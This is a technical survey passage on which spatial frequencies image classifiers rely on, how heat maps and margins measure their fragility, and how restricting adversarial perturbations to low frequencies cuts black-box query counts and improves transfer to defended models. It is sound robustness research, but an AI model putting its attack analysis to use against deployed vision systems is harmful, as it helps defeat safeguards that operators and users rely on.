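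Yin and colleagues trained and tested an ImageNet network on filtered pictures. The filter kept a square of width 45 around frequency zero, which lets through up to 22 cycles in each direction, or 4 per cent of the coefficients. By the 1/f² law, these coefficients hold about two thirds of the energy. The network labelled 70.8 per cent of the test pictures correctly, compared with 76.2 per cent for a network trained on intact pictures. On the 32-pixel pictures of CIFAR-10, a filter that let through up to 7 cycles lowered accuracy from 96 to 92 per cent.

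Yin and colleagues also filtered pictures much more severely, until they looked like simple blobs of colour, and accuracy was still above 30 per cent with a thousand classes to choose from. The accuracy of more than 50 per cent mentioned earlier, on fine detail that people can hardly see, is a good argument against equating meaning with low frequencies. But people can hardly see that detail because its contrast is so low. To print the pictures, Yin and colleagues had to subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation. Berman and colleagues did much the same to their pictures before people named 69 per cent of the high-frequency scenes. So people may also be able to use some of the information that networks find in faint detail when the contrast is raised.

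Yin and colleagues found that removing low frequencies reduces accuracy much faster than removing high ones.

Another of their filters removed only the average brightness and the waves that vary purely across the picture or purely down it. By the 1/f² law, these waves hold about a fifth of the energy left after the mean is removed. A network trained without them still reached 75.0 per cent, so a substantial amount of low-frequency energy was nearly irrelevant to the label.

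In *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019) trained a ResNet-18, a common image network, on only the low or only the high frequencies of CIFAR-10 pictures, then tested it on unfiltered pictures. Guessing would give 10 per cent accuracy.

| Border (cycles per image) | Trained on the part below | Trained on the part above |
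|---|---|---|
| 4 | 61.7% | 20.0% |
| 8 | 71.5% | 9.2% |
| 12 | 75.2% | 10.0% |
| 16 | 77.1% | 12.8% |

The comparison favours the networks trained on the low part, which seem to do far better. The networks trained on the high part classified at least 93 per cent of their training pictures correctly, so they had learned something from them. But the test pictures added strong broad waves that had been absent from their training, while for the networks trained on the low part they added only weak, fine waves. The table therefore measures how well training on one band carries over to whole pictures, which the energy of the missing band directly affects. It can't be compared with the results of Yin and colleagues, who used the same filter in training and testing.

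A second experiment by Wang and colleagues gives better evidence that low frequencies are linked to meaning. They trained one network on CIFAR-10 with the correct labels and another with shuffled labels. During training, they tested each network on the training pictures with everything above 4 cycles filtered out. The first network got about 40 per cent right after a single pass through the data. The second could label hardly any of them, even though it eventually memorised the unfiltered set. Both networks saw the same pictures, so the energy in the low frequencies can't alone explain why the first network picked them up so early. Wang and colleagues suggest that the labels follow the coarse features people notice, because people organised and labelled the dataset.

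Maiya and colleagues divided the 64 DCT patterns of an 8-by-8 block into four bands and, during training, dropped a chosen percentage of one band at random. They then tested on intact pictures. Dropping 90 per cent of the lowest band lowered accuracy by about 2 percentage points on CIFAR-10, about 10 on TinyImageNet (a reduced ImageNet with smaller pictures) and about 35 on ImageNet. Dropping most of the highest band made almost no difference, except on CIFAR-10.

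Maiya and colleagues kept a random tenth of the band each time, so their networks still trained on some low frequencies and could handle them in the test. This is why they lost only 2 points, while the CIFAR-10 networks in the table above, which were trained without low frequencies, did barely better than guessing.

The 35-point figure for ImageNet also has a limit. It shows that the networks need something in the range up to about 56 cycles per image, but not that they need the lowest part of that range. The lowest of the four bands contains patterns with up to about two cycles per block, which is 56 cycles per image in a 224-pixel picture but only 8 in a CIFAR-10 picture. On ImageNet, the band therefore includes most of the octave that people use to recognize objects.

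These accuracies don't show that a network recognises pictures the way people do. In *Understanding robustness and generalization of artificial neural networks through Fourier masks*, Karantzas, Besier and colleagues (2022) reduced pictures to the few frequencies that a trained network needed to keep its accuracy, and people could not recognise the reduced pictures.

### Edges, and why phase matters more than amplitude

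A blurred photograph and a line drawing can both show the same dog because an edge leaves traces at many frequencies. Take a row of pixels that jumps from dark to light at x = 0. We can build it from sine waves:

sin x + ⅓ sin 3x + ⅕ sin 5x + …

Every wave in this sum rises through zero at x = 0, so the position of the edge survives whether we keep only the first few waves or remove them. The first few add up to a softened step, while the rest add up to small ripples that are strongest at the jump, much like an outline.

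Now replace every sine with a cosine and leave the amplitudes as they are:

cos x + ⅓ cos 3x + ⅕ cos 5x + …

The waves now peak together at x = 0, and their sum is a spike with no step. Both rows have the same energy at every frequency and differ only in phase.

Alan Oppenheim and Jae Lim demonstrated this on photographs in *The Importance of Phase in Signals* (1981). They combined the Fourier amplitudes of one picture with the phases of another, and the result looked like the second picture. The 1/f² law helps explain why. Most photographs have similar amplitudes, so exchanging them changes fairly little, whereas the phases determine where the waves line up to form edges.

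The DCT has no separate phase, but the signs of its coefficients partly serve the same purpose. The earlier row of four pixels, 100, 120, 130 and 140, has a coefficient of −28.8 for its slowest wave. If we change this to +28.8, the row becomes 137.7, 135.6, 114.4 and 102.3. It now falls instead of rising, although every coefficient has the same energy as before.

A low-pass filter keeps both the amplitude and the phase of every wave it lets through, so a blurred picture still has its coarse edges in the right places. The phase result is therefore not evidence that high frequencies carry more of the meaning than low ones. It does show that we can't infer meaning from energy, because energy depends only on the amplitudes. In a related control, Berman and colleagues scanned people's brains while showing them noise with random phases, at frequencies from the same range as their filtered scenes.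 The scene-processing areas responded only weakly.

### How small is the thing to be named?

Whether the low band is enough depends on the size of the details that decide the answer. Describing a light or dark detail takes about half a cycle across its width. If the detail covers a fraction s of the picture, it therefore needs waves of about

f ≈ 1/(2s) cycles per image

Printed text is an extreme case. A capital E has three bars and two gaps, each a fifth of the letter's height, so it needs about 2.5 cycles from top to bottom. If the letter is a quarter of the image's height, as on a road sign seen up close, that is 10 cycles per image, which a 32-pixel thumbnail can preserve. On a photographed page where each letter takes up a fiftieth of the height, it is 125 cycles. An image 224 pixels high can hold at most 112, so the letters would be illegible even without filtering.

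Telling bird species apart falls somewhere in between. The outline and overall colour of a perched bird that fills half the frame survive heavy blurring. But if two species differ only in a pale ring around the eye, and the ring is 1 per cent as wide as the picture, separating them takes about 50 cycles per picture width. This agrees with earlier studies, described by Wiesmann and colleagues, in which people used a wider range of frequencies, including higher ones, as the categories became more specific.

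However, a specific category doesn't always require fine detail. ImageNet's thousand classes include more than a hundred breeds of dog. If the network that Yin and colleagues trained on waves up to 22 cycles had failed on every breed, that alone would have lowered its accuracy by roughly 8 percentage points, assuming dogs are about as hard as the average class. Its accuracy fell by 5.4 points in total, so many breeds evidently differ enough in colour, build or coat to be told apart in a blurred picture.

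### A narrower version of the claim

For photographs and fairly broad questions, the evidence indicates that **frequencies below about 16 to 22 cycles per image are usually enough to name the kind of scene or the main object** almost as often as the whole picture allows. This is true for people when the picture is in colour and they have time to look at it, but they need frequencies up to about 32 cycles per image when it is grey. It is true for networks when they have trained on pictures filtered in the same way.

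Low frequencies can carry enough information to recognize what a picture shows, but they don't carry most of the meaning, because higher frequencies often contain the same information. People naming objects in intact pictures rely more on the octave around 28 to 56 cycles. Waves below 16 cycles will also usually miss any detail narrower than about one thirtieth of the picture, however much of the energy they hold.

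## Which frequencies do trained image models respond to?

Low and high frequencies often carry the same information about a picture's subject, so a network trained on whole pictures can rely on either. Which it relies on matters for security, because small changes do the most damage at the frequencies the network weights most heavily. A short calculation shows why these can be the high frequencies, even though the low ones hold most of the energy.

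### A faint feature can get the larger weight

Suppose a classifier has to tell cats from dogs using two numbers per picture, the strengths of one broad wave and one fine wave. For the broad wave, the averages for cats and dogs differ by 10, and the standard deviation within each class is 20. For the fine wave, the averages differ by 0.5 and the standard deviation is 1. In both cases the difference is half the standard deviation, so either wave alone would separate the classes equally well.

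Assume that the variation follows a bell curve, is the same in both classes, and is independent between the two waves. The best classifier then compares how probable the picture is under each class. For a wave with value x, class averages a and b, and variance σ², the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities is

[(x − b)² − (x − a)²] / 2σ² = (a − b)(x − m) / σ²

where m is the midpoint between a and b. The classifier adds up these logarithms and answers "cat" if the sum is positive. The weight of each wave is therefore the class difference divided by the variance.

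| | Broad wave | Fine wave |
|---|---|---|
| Class difference | 10 | 0.5 |
| Standard deviation | 20 | 1 |
| Weight | 10/400 = 0.025 | 0.5/1 = 0.5 |
| Change that takes an average cat to the boundary | 10 | 0.5 |

The fine wave gets a weight 20 times larger because its values are 20 times smaller and would otherwise hardly affect the answer. But the large weight magnifies an attacker's changes just as much as it magnifies the natural differences between cats and dogs.

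The most efficient attack changes each wave in proportion to its weight, which puts 99.75 per cent of the attack's energy into the fine wave. The broad wave, by contrast, accounts for 99.75 per cent of the variance within each class.

The same reasoning applies to a whole spectrum. Write s for the class difference divided by the standard deviation, so that the weight is s/σ. In photographs that follow the 1/f² law, σ falls as 1/f, which gives

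weight ∝ s × f

If every wave separated the classes equally well, so that s was constant, sensitivity would rise in proportion to frequency. If s falls as 1/f, sensitivity is the same at every frequency, and if s falls faster than that, the network is most sensitive at low frequencies. So even in this simple model, sensitivity depends on both the energy spectrum and how quickly information about the label decreases with frequency, which can differ between datasets. Real networks aren't linear and the waves in real images aren't independent, so the formula explains how a pattern could arise but can't predict it for a given network.

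### When the faint part decides the answer

Wang and colleagues found real pictures whose predicted label depends on faint high-frequency content. They split CIFAR-10 test pictures into low- and high-frequency parts at 12 cycles per image. By the 1/f² law, the high-frequency part holds about 14 per cent of the energy, and people can barely see it. In eight examples, a ResNet-18 correctly labelled the whole picture and the high-frequency part alone, but mislabelled the low-frequency part, which looks almost the same as the original.

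The researchers selected these eight examples, which therefore show that this can happen but not how often. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo, 2023) reports accuracy on a whole test set. A ResNet-50 trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures labelled 94.9 per cent of them correctly. Its accuracy fell to 78.1 per cent when all frequencies above 11 cycles were removed, a cutoff close to the border in the eight examples. With the cutoff at 7 cycles, accuracy fell to 24.9 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for guessing.

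The low frequencies still contained the information needed for classification, though. In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) used a similar filter, with a cutoff at 7.5 cycles, and an ordinary network's accuracy fell to 27 per cent on the filtered pictures. The same type of network trained on the filtered pictures reached about 90 per cent on ordinary ones. The ordinary network had learned to depend on high-frequency content, so removing it was a large perturbation in directions that the network weighted heavily.

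Filtering reduces accuracy less on larger images. Krishnamachari's group also trained a ResNet-50 on 25 classes of ImageNet, at 224 pixels. With a cutoff at 20 cycles, which keeps only 2.5 per cent of the frequencies, its accuracy fell from 84.6 to 54.2 per cent. The 7-cycle cutoff on CIFAR-10 keeps about 15 per cent of the frequencies but reduced accuracy far more.

Networks trained on ImageNet pictures can also depend on frequencies that people don't need. Karantzas and colleagues identified the few frequencies that a network needed for each picture, then removed only those. People could still recognise the pictures, but the network's performance fell by about 45 per cent.

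### Low frequencies first, high frequencies later

The network that Wang and colleagues trained with correct labels learned the low frequencies almost at once and the high ones only gradually. A network can learn in this order and still depend on the high frequencies once trained, as the example with two waves shows.

Suppose the classifier learns its weights by gradient descent, starting from zero. The first step changes each weight in proportion to its class difference, so the broad wave's weight grows 20 times as much as the fine wave's. If training minimises squared error, each weight then approaches its final value at a speed that depends on the variance of its wave, and the broad wave's weight does so roughly 400 times faster. It soon settles at a small value. The fine wave's weight keeps growing long afterwards, until it is 20 times as large as the broad wave's, so the classifier ends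 up more sensitive to the fine wave even though it learned the broad wave first.

Wang's group explains the order similarly. They think learning the link between low frequencies and labels reduces the loss fastest early in training.

Researchers sometimes connect this order with "spectral bias", also known as the frequency principle, but that term usually refers to another kind of frequency. *Exploring The Effect of High-frequency Components in GANs Training* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes image frequency, which is the spatial frequency discussed so far, from response frequency, which is how quickly a network's output changes as its input changes. The paper summarises experiments on response frequency by Rahaman, Xu and others, which found that networks fit slowly varying functions before rapidly varying ones.

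A model's response frequency can be completely different from the image frequencies it is sensitive to. The cat-and-dog classifier above has a very low response frequency, since its score changes along a straight line as either wave gets stronger, yet it is most sensitive to a high image frequency. A rule that outputs "cat" when the average brightness is 100, "dog" at 101 and "cat" again at 102 uses only the lowest image frequency, but its output flips at every step. Spectral bias therefore doesn't imply that networks learn broad waves before fine ones. It is relevant to fragility in general, because a function with strong high response frequencies can change a lot when its input changes a little, but it doesn't indicate which image frequencies a model is fragile to.

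### Fourier heat maps

A direct way to find the fragile frequencies is to add one wave at a time. For their Fourier heat map, Yin and colleagues take a wave U(i, j) of length 1 with frequency (i, j), scale it to a fixed l2 norm v, and add it to every test picture X with a random sign r:

X′ = X + r v U(i, j)

The network's error rate on these pictures sets the colour of one point on the map, and repeating the test at other frequencies fills in the rest. The map shows how fragile the network is to noise of each frequency. Because the wave isn't tailored to the picture, a determined attacker could cause more errors than the map shows.

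On CIFAR-10, noise with a norm of 4 caused an ordinary network to make many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. That norm amounts to a typical change of at least 18/255 in each pixel value, more than twice the usual budget for attacks on this dataset. On ImageNet, with a norm of 15.7, the error map looked similar, and some waves pushed accuracy below 30 per cent. But the ImageNet map stops at 31 cycles in each direction, while a 224-pixel picture can hold up to 112, so the map omits nearly three quarters of the range in each direction.

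In *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks*, Tsuzuku and Sato (2018) added waves from across the whole frequency range to the inputs of four networks trained on ImageNet and counted how many predictions changed. All four networks were most sensitive in the middle of the spectrum and relatively robust at high frequencies. Heat maps therefore support, for CIFAR-10 but not for ImageNet, the common statement that ordinary models are fragile at all but the lowest frequencies. The two ImageNet results are compatible if sensitivity rises from the lowest frequencies, peaks, and then falls beyond the edge of the smaller map.

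The example with two waves suggests why changing the very lowest frequencies does so little damage. Photographs differ most in their broadest waves because of lighting, sky and background, so a network has to tolerate large changes in those waves to classify ordinary pictures.

Adding a single wave to images can change many of a network's predictions. Tsuzuku and Sato added the same wave to every ImageNet picture, changing no pixel value by more than 10/255, and 35 to 50 per cent of predictions changed, depending on the network. Random noise within the same limit changed 8 to 12 per cent. On CIFAR-10, a wave chosen for each network changed 51 to 82 per cent of predictions, and noise changed 5 to 8 per cent. Altering one pixel by the largest possible amount changed almost no predictions.

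### The spectrum of an adversarial perturbation

A gradient-based attack tailors its perturbation to one image and one network, so the perturbation's spectrum depends on which frequencies were most useful for the attack. Yin and colleagues attacked every CIFAR-10 test image with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps in the direction that raises the loss while keeping the perturbation within a size limit. They then averaged the spectra of the successful perturbations.

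For an ordinary network, the energy of the perturbations was spread about evenly over all the waves. Yin's group also describes these perturbations as high-frequency compared with photographs. Both descriptions are right because most waves are high-frequency. In a 32-by-32-pixel picture, an even spectrum has 80 per cent of its energy above 8 cycles per picture, compared with about 28 per cent for a photograph that follows the 1/f² law.

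For an adversarially trained network, the perturbations had most of their energy at low frequencies, much as photographs do. In the heat map, this network resisted high-frequency noise far better than the ordinary network, but it resisted noise at the very lowest frequencies somewhat worse. When the noise contained at most one cycle in each direction, the ordinary network made less than half as many errors as the adversarially trained one.

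The cat-and-dog example offers a simple explanation. Suppose the attack used in training can change a wave's strength by 0.25. If it shifts the fine wave of every cat towards the dogs and that of every dog towards the cats, the class difference of 0.5 disappears, and the classifier can't use that wave to tell them apart. The same attack on the broad wave only reduces the difference from 10 to 9.5. Adversarial training would then push the classifier towards the broad wave, which still separates the classes under attack.

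But real networks may not work this way. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues tracked the perturbations during adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and found hardly any high-frequency energy in them at any stage. Yet the network's robustness increased most at high frequencies. Since the attacks barely changed the high frequencies, they can't have erased the features there.

The researchers propose that a small change to the training data in one direction can alter how a network uses a different direction. They demonstrated this with artificial data that had 100 dimensions, two of which were informative. Along one, the classes differed by a small constant offset. Along the other, they alternated in stripes 10 units wide. When the offset was below 0.2, the network nearly ignored it and separated the classes by the stripes. Above 0.5, the network abruptly switched to using the offset instead.

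The mechanism exists, but the experiment doesn't establish that it operates on CIFAR-10. A network under attack may instead never come to rely on high frequencies. Because an attack puts its energy where the current network is sensitive, the perturbations made against such a network would contain few high frequencies.

That dependence on the current network also limits what the spectra can prove. Krishnamachari and colleagues found that the spectra of PGD perturbations closely matched those of the networks' gradients, but they point out that this is expected because PGD moves along the gradient. Tsuzuku and Sato provide better corroboration because their heat maps need no gradients. They examined perturbations that another group had computed for ImageNet networks, each designed to work on many images. These perturbations were strong at the low and middle frequencies where the heat maps showed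 sensitivity.

### CIFAR-10 is not ImageNet

By 2021, researchers had conflicting evidence about whether adversarial perturbations were a high-frequency phenomenon. Maiya and colleagues traced much of the conflict to the choice of dataset. They made two measurements using the 64 DCT patterns of an 8-by-8 block. In one, they calculated how strongly the network's top score responded to each pattern in a perturbation, averaged over the validation images. In the other, they restricted an attack to a single pattern and measured the remaining accuracy.

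On CIFAR-10, high-frequency patterns did the most damage to ordinary networks, but after adversarial training low-frequency patterns did the most. On ImageNet and TinyImageNet, ordinary networks were already most sensitive to low and middle frequencies, and adversarial training made them more robust across the whole spectrum without reversing the order. The idea that adversarial training shifts a network's sensitivity from high to low frequencies therefore comes largely from CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, sensitivity shifts less, from the middle frequencies towards the low ones.

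One objection is that "high" and "low" frequencies mean different things in pictures of different sizes. In a CIFAR-10 picture, which is four blocks wide, the finest wave along one side of a block has a frequency of 14 cycles per image, the same as the slowest wave in a block of an ImageNet picture. Relative to the size of the subject, one dataset's "high" patterns therefore begin to overlap with the other's "low" patterns. To test for this, Maiya's group shrank the ImageNet and TinyImageNet pictures and trained new networks, and they report similar behaviour at the smaller sizes. They also found the same pattern of results with another architecture, VGG-16, and with attacks limited by the l2 norm.

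Krishnamachari and colleagues compared networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. Images in both datasets are 32 pixels wide, which avoids the problem of size. The CIFAR-10 network was most sensitive to high frequencies and the SVHN network to low ones. This fits the formula s × f if the information in SVHN images fades quickly with frequency, which is plausible because the digits' strokes take up a good part of the frame.

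Their method starts from the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. The Fourier transform preserves lengths and angles, so transforming this gradient gives the network's sensitivity to each wave. They then square these sensitivities and add them up in rings of equal frequency. Rings farther out contain more waves until they reach the edge of the square spectrum, so a network equally sensitive to every wave would appear to favour higher frequencies up to that point.

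Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues avoided this effect by comparing bands with equal numbers of DCT waves. For each band they looked for the margin, the l2 norm of the smallest perturbation within the band that changes the network's prediction. A small margin means high sensitivity. Their results are in this table with the others.

| Study | What it measures | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsuzuku and Sato | Predictions changed by one wave | Sensitive spots that vary with the network | Most sensitive in the middle |
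| Yin and colleagues | Errors caused by one wave | Fragile except at the lowest frequencies | The same, up to 31 cycles |
| Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues | Margin in equal bands | Nearly even | Most sensitive at low frequencies |
| Maiya and colleagues | Gradients and attacks, by block pattern | Most sensitive at high frequencies | Most sensitive at low to middle frequencies |
| Krishnamachari and colleagues | Gradient energy, added up in rings | Most sensitive at high frequencies | Most sensitive in the middle |

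Summing over rings may explain part of the disagreement about CIFAR-10, because a model that is equally sensitive to every wave appears to prefer high frequencies once the waves in each ring are added up. For ImageNet, summing would also put the peak at a higher frequency than comparing individual waves does. The ImageNet peak is not at the highest frequencies in any of these measurements.

### Is it the data or the architecture?

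Tsuzuku and Sato looked for the cause in the architecture. A convolutional layer applies the same small filter across the whole picture. If the input is a pure wave and the picture wraps around at its edges, the output is a wave of the same frequency, though its strength and position may change. The operation in Strang's proof, which doubles each pixel and subtracts its two neighbours, is a filter of this kind. It multiplies the finest wave by 4, so three such layers in a row, with nothing between them, multiply it by 64.

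Tsuzuku and Sato prove that in any stack of this kind, the layers amplify a single Fourier wave more than any other input. If some layers skip pixels, the most amplified input is a mixture of a few waves. Small filters also can't pick out one frequency precisely. A layer with filters 3 pixels wide, trained to respond as strongly as possible to one wave, also responded strongly to waves of similar frequency. This explains why the sensitive points on a heat map form patches.

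The proof leaves out the nonlinear steps between layers, which real networks depend on. To test their explanation, the researchers drew heat maps for fully connected networks, which have no sliding filters, and in most cases found no comparable sensitive spots. This supports the explanation, but fully connected networks also usually classify photographs much less accurately, so the filters aren't the only difference. The argument explains why pure waves make effective perturbations but not which waves do, because that depends on the filters the network learns.

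Another architectural idea is that small filters favour fine detail because they cover only a few pixels at a time. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues tested the role of architecture more strictly by reversing the order of the DCT coefficients in every picture, which swapped broad waves with fine ones, and training new networks on the altered pictures. If the architecture fixed the sensitivity, the margins would have stayed the same at each frequency. On ImageNet and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the small margins mostly moved to the high frequencies along with the data, though the result wasn't an exact mirror image. On CIFAR-10, where the margins had been nearly even, the reversal had no obvious effect.

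This is strong evidence that the data matter more than the architecture. It can't show which property of the data matters, because the reversal moves the energy and the label information together.

Ortiz-Jiménez's group argues that a network forms boundaries only along directions that help separate the classes in its training data, and becomes almost insensitive to all others. To test this, they removed the high frequencies from the CIFAR-10 training images, and the margins at those frequencies grew much larger. Even a network already trained on the full images lost its sensitivity to them after a few more passes through the filtered images.

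A small margin is therefore good evidence that a network uses information in that direction, but a large margin doesn't rule out usable information there. Ordinary ImageNet networks have large margins at high frequencies, even though Yin's group showed, by training a network on fine detail alone, that those frequencies contain usable information. The researchers accept that the high frequencies in MNIST might also hold information that the network doesn't use. Margins also depend on scale. In the cat-and-dog example, the two waves are equally informative, but an average cat is 10 units from the boundary along the broad wave and half a unit along the fine one.

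The training method can also change which frequencies a network is most sensitive to, even when the data and architecture stay the same. Krishnamachari and colleagues added a training penalty for sensitivity outside the low band, and the trained networks were most sensitive within that band. On CIFAR-10, this lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures from 94.9 to 87.1 per cent. On their ImageNet classes, accuracy barely changed, falling from 84.6 to 84.4 per cent. Some of the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy therefore depended on sensitivity to higher frequencies, while the ImageNet network's accuracy hardly did.

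They also compared several architectures from a public library, already trained on ImageNet. InceptionV3 was more sensitive to low frequencies. ResNet-18 and two other networks responded across the spectrum, but less at the high end. The Vision Transformer, which cuts a picture into patches and relates every patch to every other, was sensitive to middle and high frequencies, so networks built mainly from convolutions are not the only ones sensitive to fine detail. Differences in how the networks' developers trained them could explain some of the contrast.

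These measurements date from 2018 to 2023, and nearly all of them concern convolutional networks that learned from labelled pictures. The large pretrained encoders of 2025 and 2026 differ in architecture, training data and training objective, and the experiments above indicate that each of these can move the sensitive band. **A heat map from an older ImageNet classifier is therefore a weak guide to where a current encoder is fragile.**

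## What does an attacker gain by staying in low frequencies?

An attacker who has a model's gradient can use it to find which frequencies to change in each picture, but an attacker without it has to guess. Since 2018 the usual guess has been the low band. Staying there might reduce the number of queries the attacker needs, make the perturbation transfer better to another model, or help it survive preprocessing such as compression. The evidence differs for each benefit, and a short calculation predicts part of the reduction in queries.

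### Random steps and guided steps

A small perturbation δ changes a model's score by roughly the dot product of δ and the gradient G, which is the sum of their coefficient-by-coefficient products. Suppose the picture has m coefficients and the attacker changes only n of them. Let g be the share of G's squared length that lies in those n coefficients.

A random step of length ρ over all m coefficients typically changes the score by ρ|G|/√m, because the step spreads its length over m directions and only the part along the gradient counts. Inside the band, the gradient has length √g |G| and the step spreads over n directions. The random step therefore improves by a factor of

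(√g |G| / √n) / (|G| / √m) = √(g · m/n)

If the band holds 1/64 of the coefficients, this factor is √(64g). For a gradient spread evenly over the spectrum, g is 1/64 and the factor is 1, so a smaller search space does not help by itself. The attacker gains only if the band contains more than its share of the gradient (g > 1/64).

Staying in the low-frequency band only hinders an attacker who can follow the gradient. The best step of length ρ changes the score by ρ|G| in the whole space and by √g ρ|G| in the band, so a perturbation in the band must be 1/√g times as long to have the same effect. Its mean squared error (MSE), the average squared change per pixel value, is then 1/g times as large. We can therefore estimate g from a white-box attack and use it to predict how much a blind attacker gains by staying in the band.

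Guo and colleagues ran a white-box attack that searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. They first used all frequencies of 224-pixel ImageNet pictures, then only smaller and smaller low-frequency corners of the DCT coefficients. The last two columns below come from applying the formulas to their results.

| Indices kept per axis | Highest frequency (cycles per image) | Coefficients | Success | MSE | Implied g | Random-step gain |
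|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 111.5 | 150,528 | 100% | 2.78 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 | 1 |
| 1/8 | 13.5 | 2,352 | 100% | 6.94 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.40 | 5.1 |
| 1/16 | 6.5 | 588 | 95.5% | 1.61 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.17 | 6.6 |
| 1/32 | 3 | 147 | 56.0% | 1.56 × 10⁻⁴ | – | – |

When the attack is restricted to the lowest eighth of the frequency range in each direction, it still works on every picture. The MSE rises 2.5 times, which takes the typical change to a pixel value from about 1.3/255 to only 2.1/255. This rise implies that about 40 per cent of the squared gradient lies in 1.6 per cent of the coefficients, and that a random step among them has about five times the effect of one of the same size across all frequencies.

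The bottom row has a lower MSE than the row above it, even though the smaller corner lies inside the larger one and so can't offer a smaller perturbation for the same picture. Presumably the average covers only the pictures on which the attack succeeded, which are easier to attack. A milder form of this bias probably makes the figure of 6.6 too high.

Guo's group also tested blind steps by adding random noise of fixed length to 1,000 ImageNet pictures and counting how often a ResNet-50's prediction changed. Predictions changed least often with noise over the whole spectrum and most often with noise confined to a low-frequency corner of about one eighth.

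### Fewer queries

Guo and colleagues modified two existing black-box attacks to measure how many fewer queries an attacker needs when staying in low frequencies. The boundary attack, which uses only the model's labels, starts from random noise that the model mislabels. It takes a random step, moves a little closer to the original photograph, and keeps the move if the label is still wrong. Natural evolution strategies (NES), which needs a score from the model, sends slightly noisy copies of the picture and averages the noise, weighted by the loss, to estimate the gradient. In both attacks, they drew the noise from a low-frequency corner of the spectrum and changed little else.

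Staying in low frequencies cut the boundary attack's median number of queries from 4,020 to 1,128, where success meant an MSE below 0.001, a typical change of about 8/255 per pixel value. For the NES attack, which was targeted (the attacker chose the wrong label in advance), the median fell from 22,389 to 12,444. The medians cover only successful runs, but the NES success rate also rose, from 94.7 to 98.6 per cent.

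Some of the boundary attack's saving in queries may be unrelated to frequency. The original version sends two queries per round, one after the random step and one after the move towards the photograph. The low-frequency version uses a fixed step size and sends only one. Counted in rounds, the median falls from about 2,010 to about 1,128, a factor of 1.8, which happens to match the factor for NES.

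The calculation seems to imply a larger saving than that. The number of queries needed to estimate a gradient to a given accuracy is inversely proportional to the square of the random-step gain, so the corner of 1/8 should need about 26 times fewer. But the NES attack used a corner of 1/2 per axis, which holds a quarter of the coefficients, so the saving could not exceed fourfold even if the whole gradient lay inside it. The boundary attack tried corners from 1/4 down to 1/32 on each picture and used queries on the ones it dropped. A low-frequency perturbation also has to be larger to have the same effect, but both versions had to meet the same size limit.

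Li, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *QEBA*, turned the argument into a theorem about attacks that see only labels. Their attack stands at a point where the label is about to flip, sends B slightly altered copies, and averages the alterations, with a plus sign for one label and a minus sign for the other. If the alterations are tiny and at right angles to one another, the expected cosine similarity between this estimate and the true gradient (1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular) is

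c · √g · √(B/n)

where c is about 0.8 when n is large. With 100 queries over all 150,528 coefficients, the similarity is about 0.02. The estimate is almost perpendicular to the gradient, yet attacks built on such estimates still work, given enough rounds.

Li and colleagues report that a subspace with a sixteenth of the dimensions reached a share of 0.5 and raised the similarity to about 0.06. They define the share as a ratio of lengths, so g would be 0.25, but their formula then gives a similarity of only 0.04. A similarity of 0.06 fits if half of the squared gradient lay in the subspace, so that g was 0.5. This value also agrees better with Guo's results, although the two groups used different networks. In Guo's results, g was already 0.40 in the corner that spans one eighth of each axis, and a corner with a sixteenth of the coefficients contains that smaller corner. The random-step gain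 is 2 if g is 0.25 and 2.8 if g is 0.5.

They then attacked a ResNet-18 on 50 pairs of ImageNet pictures, using three subspaces of 9,408 dimensions each. The first was the low-frequency DCT corner, up to 27.5 cycles per image. The second consisted of small random grids enlarged smoothly to full size. The third consisted of the directions along which gradients from five other networks varied most, found by principal component analysis. The table gives the share of attacks that reached an MSE of 0.001.

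| Queries | Whole space | Low-frequency DCT | Enlarged grids | Principal components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 16% | 42% | 40% | 36% |
| 10,000 | 50% | 76% | 74% | 74% |
| 20,000 | 84% | 96% | 98% | 98% |

With 50 pairs, one pair is worth 2 points, so the three subspaces perform about equally well and the cosines have no particular advantage. Enlarging a small grid also produces smooth patterns, and the principal components come from gradients without any assumption about frequency. All three presumably capture a similar part of the gradient, and an attacker with no other model to study can get the benefit by making the noise smooth.

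### Four masks of equal size

In theory, a random subspace of the same size should bring no gain. Sharma and colleagues ran the corresponding experiment for gradient-based attacks. They took the winning attack from the NeurIPS 2017 competition, an iterative gradient method with momentum, and restricted it with their equal-sized low, middle, high and random masks. They tested it on 1,000 images from the competition against an undefended network, an adversarially trained one, and the competition's four leading defences, each of which put a preprocessing step in front of an adversarially trained model.

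The low mask beat the other three in every setting, so the size of the search space doesn't explain the effect. Smoothing the perturbation, or shrinking and re-enlarging it, gave results similar to the low mask's. Li's group found much the same with enlarged grids.

The low-frequency mask beat the unrestricted attack only when a defended model was involved. It improved untargeted transfer to the adversarially trained model by a wide margin, whether or not the source network was defended. It did not improve transfer between undefended networks, and it did worse than no mask in a white-box attack on an undefended network. Targeted transfer to the defended models failed with or without the mask.

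The linear argument extends to transfer. Suppose the source and the target each have a share g of their squared gradient in the band. If the two gradients agree equally well inside and outside the band, a mask removes useful directions and multiplies the effect by √g. If they agree only inside it, the part of the perturbation outside the band does nothing to the target, and a mask multiplies the effect by 1/√g. With g = 0.4, the effect falls by 37 per cent in the first case and rises by 58 per cent in the second. These figures assume a limit on the perturbation's l2 norm, while Sharma's group limited the largest change per pixel, so they don't apply exactly to that group's attacks.

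Their interpretation is that undefended models share weaknesses across the spectrum, so restricting the perturbation with a frequency mask weakens the attack somewhat. The defended models, they suggest, were harder to mislead outside the low band but almost as vulnerable as undefended ones within it.

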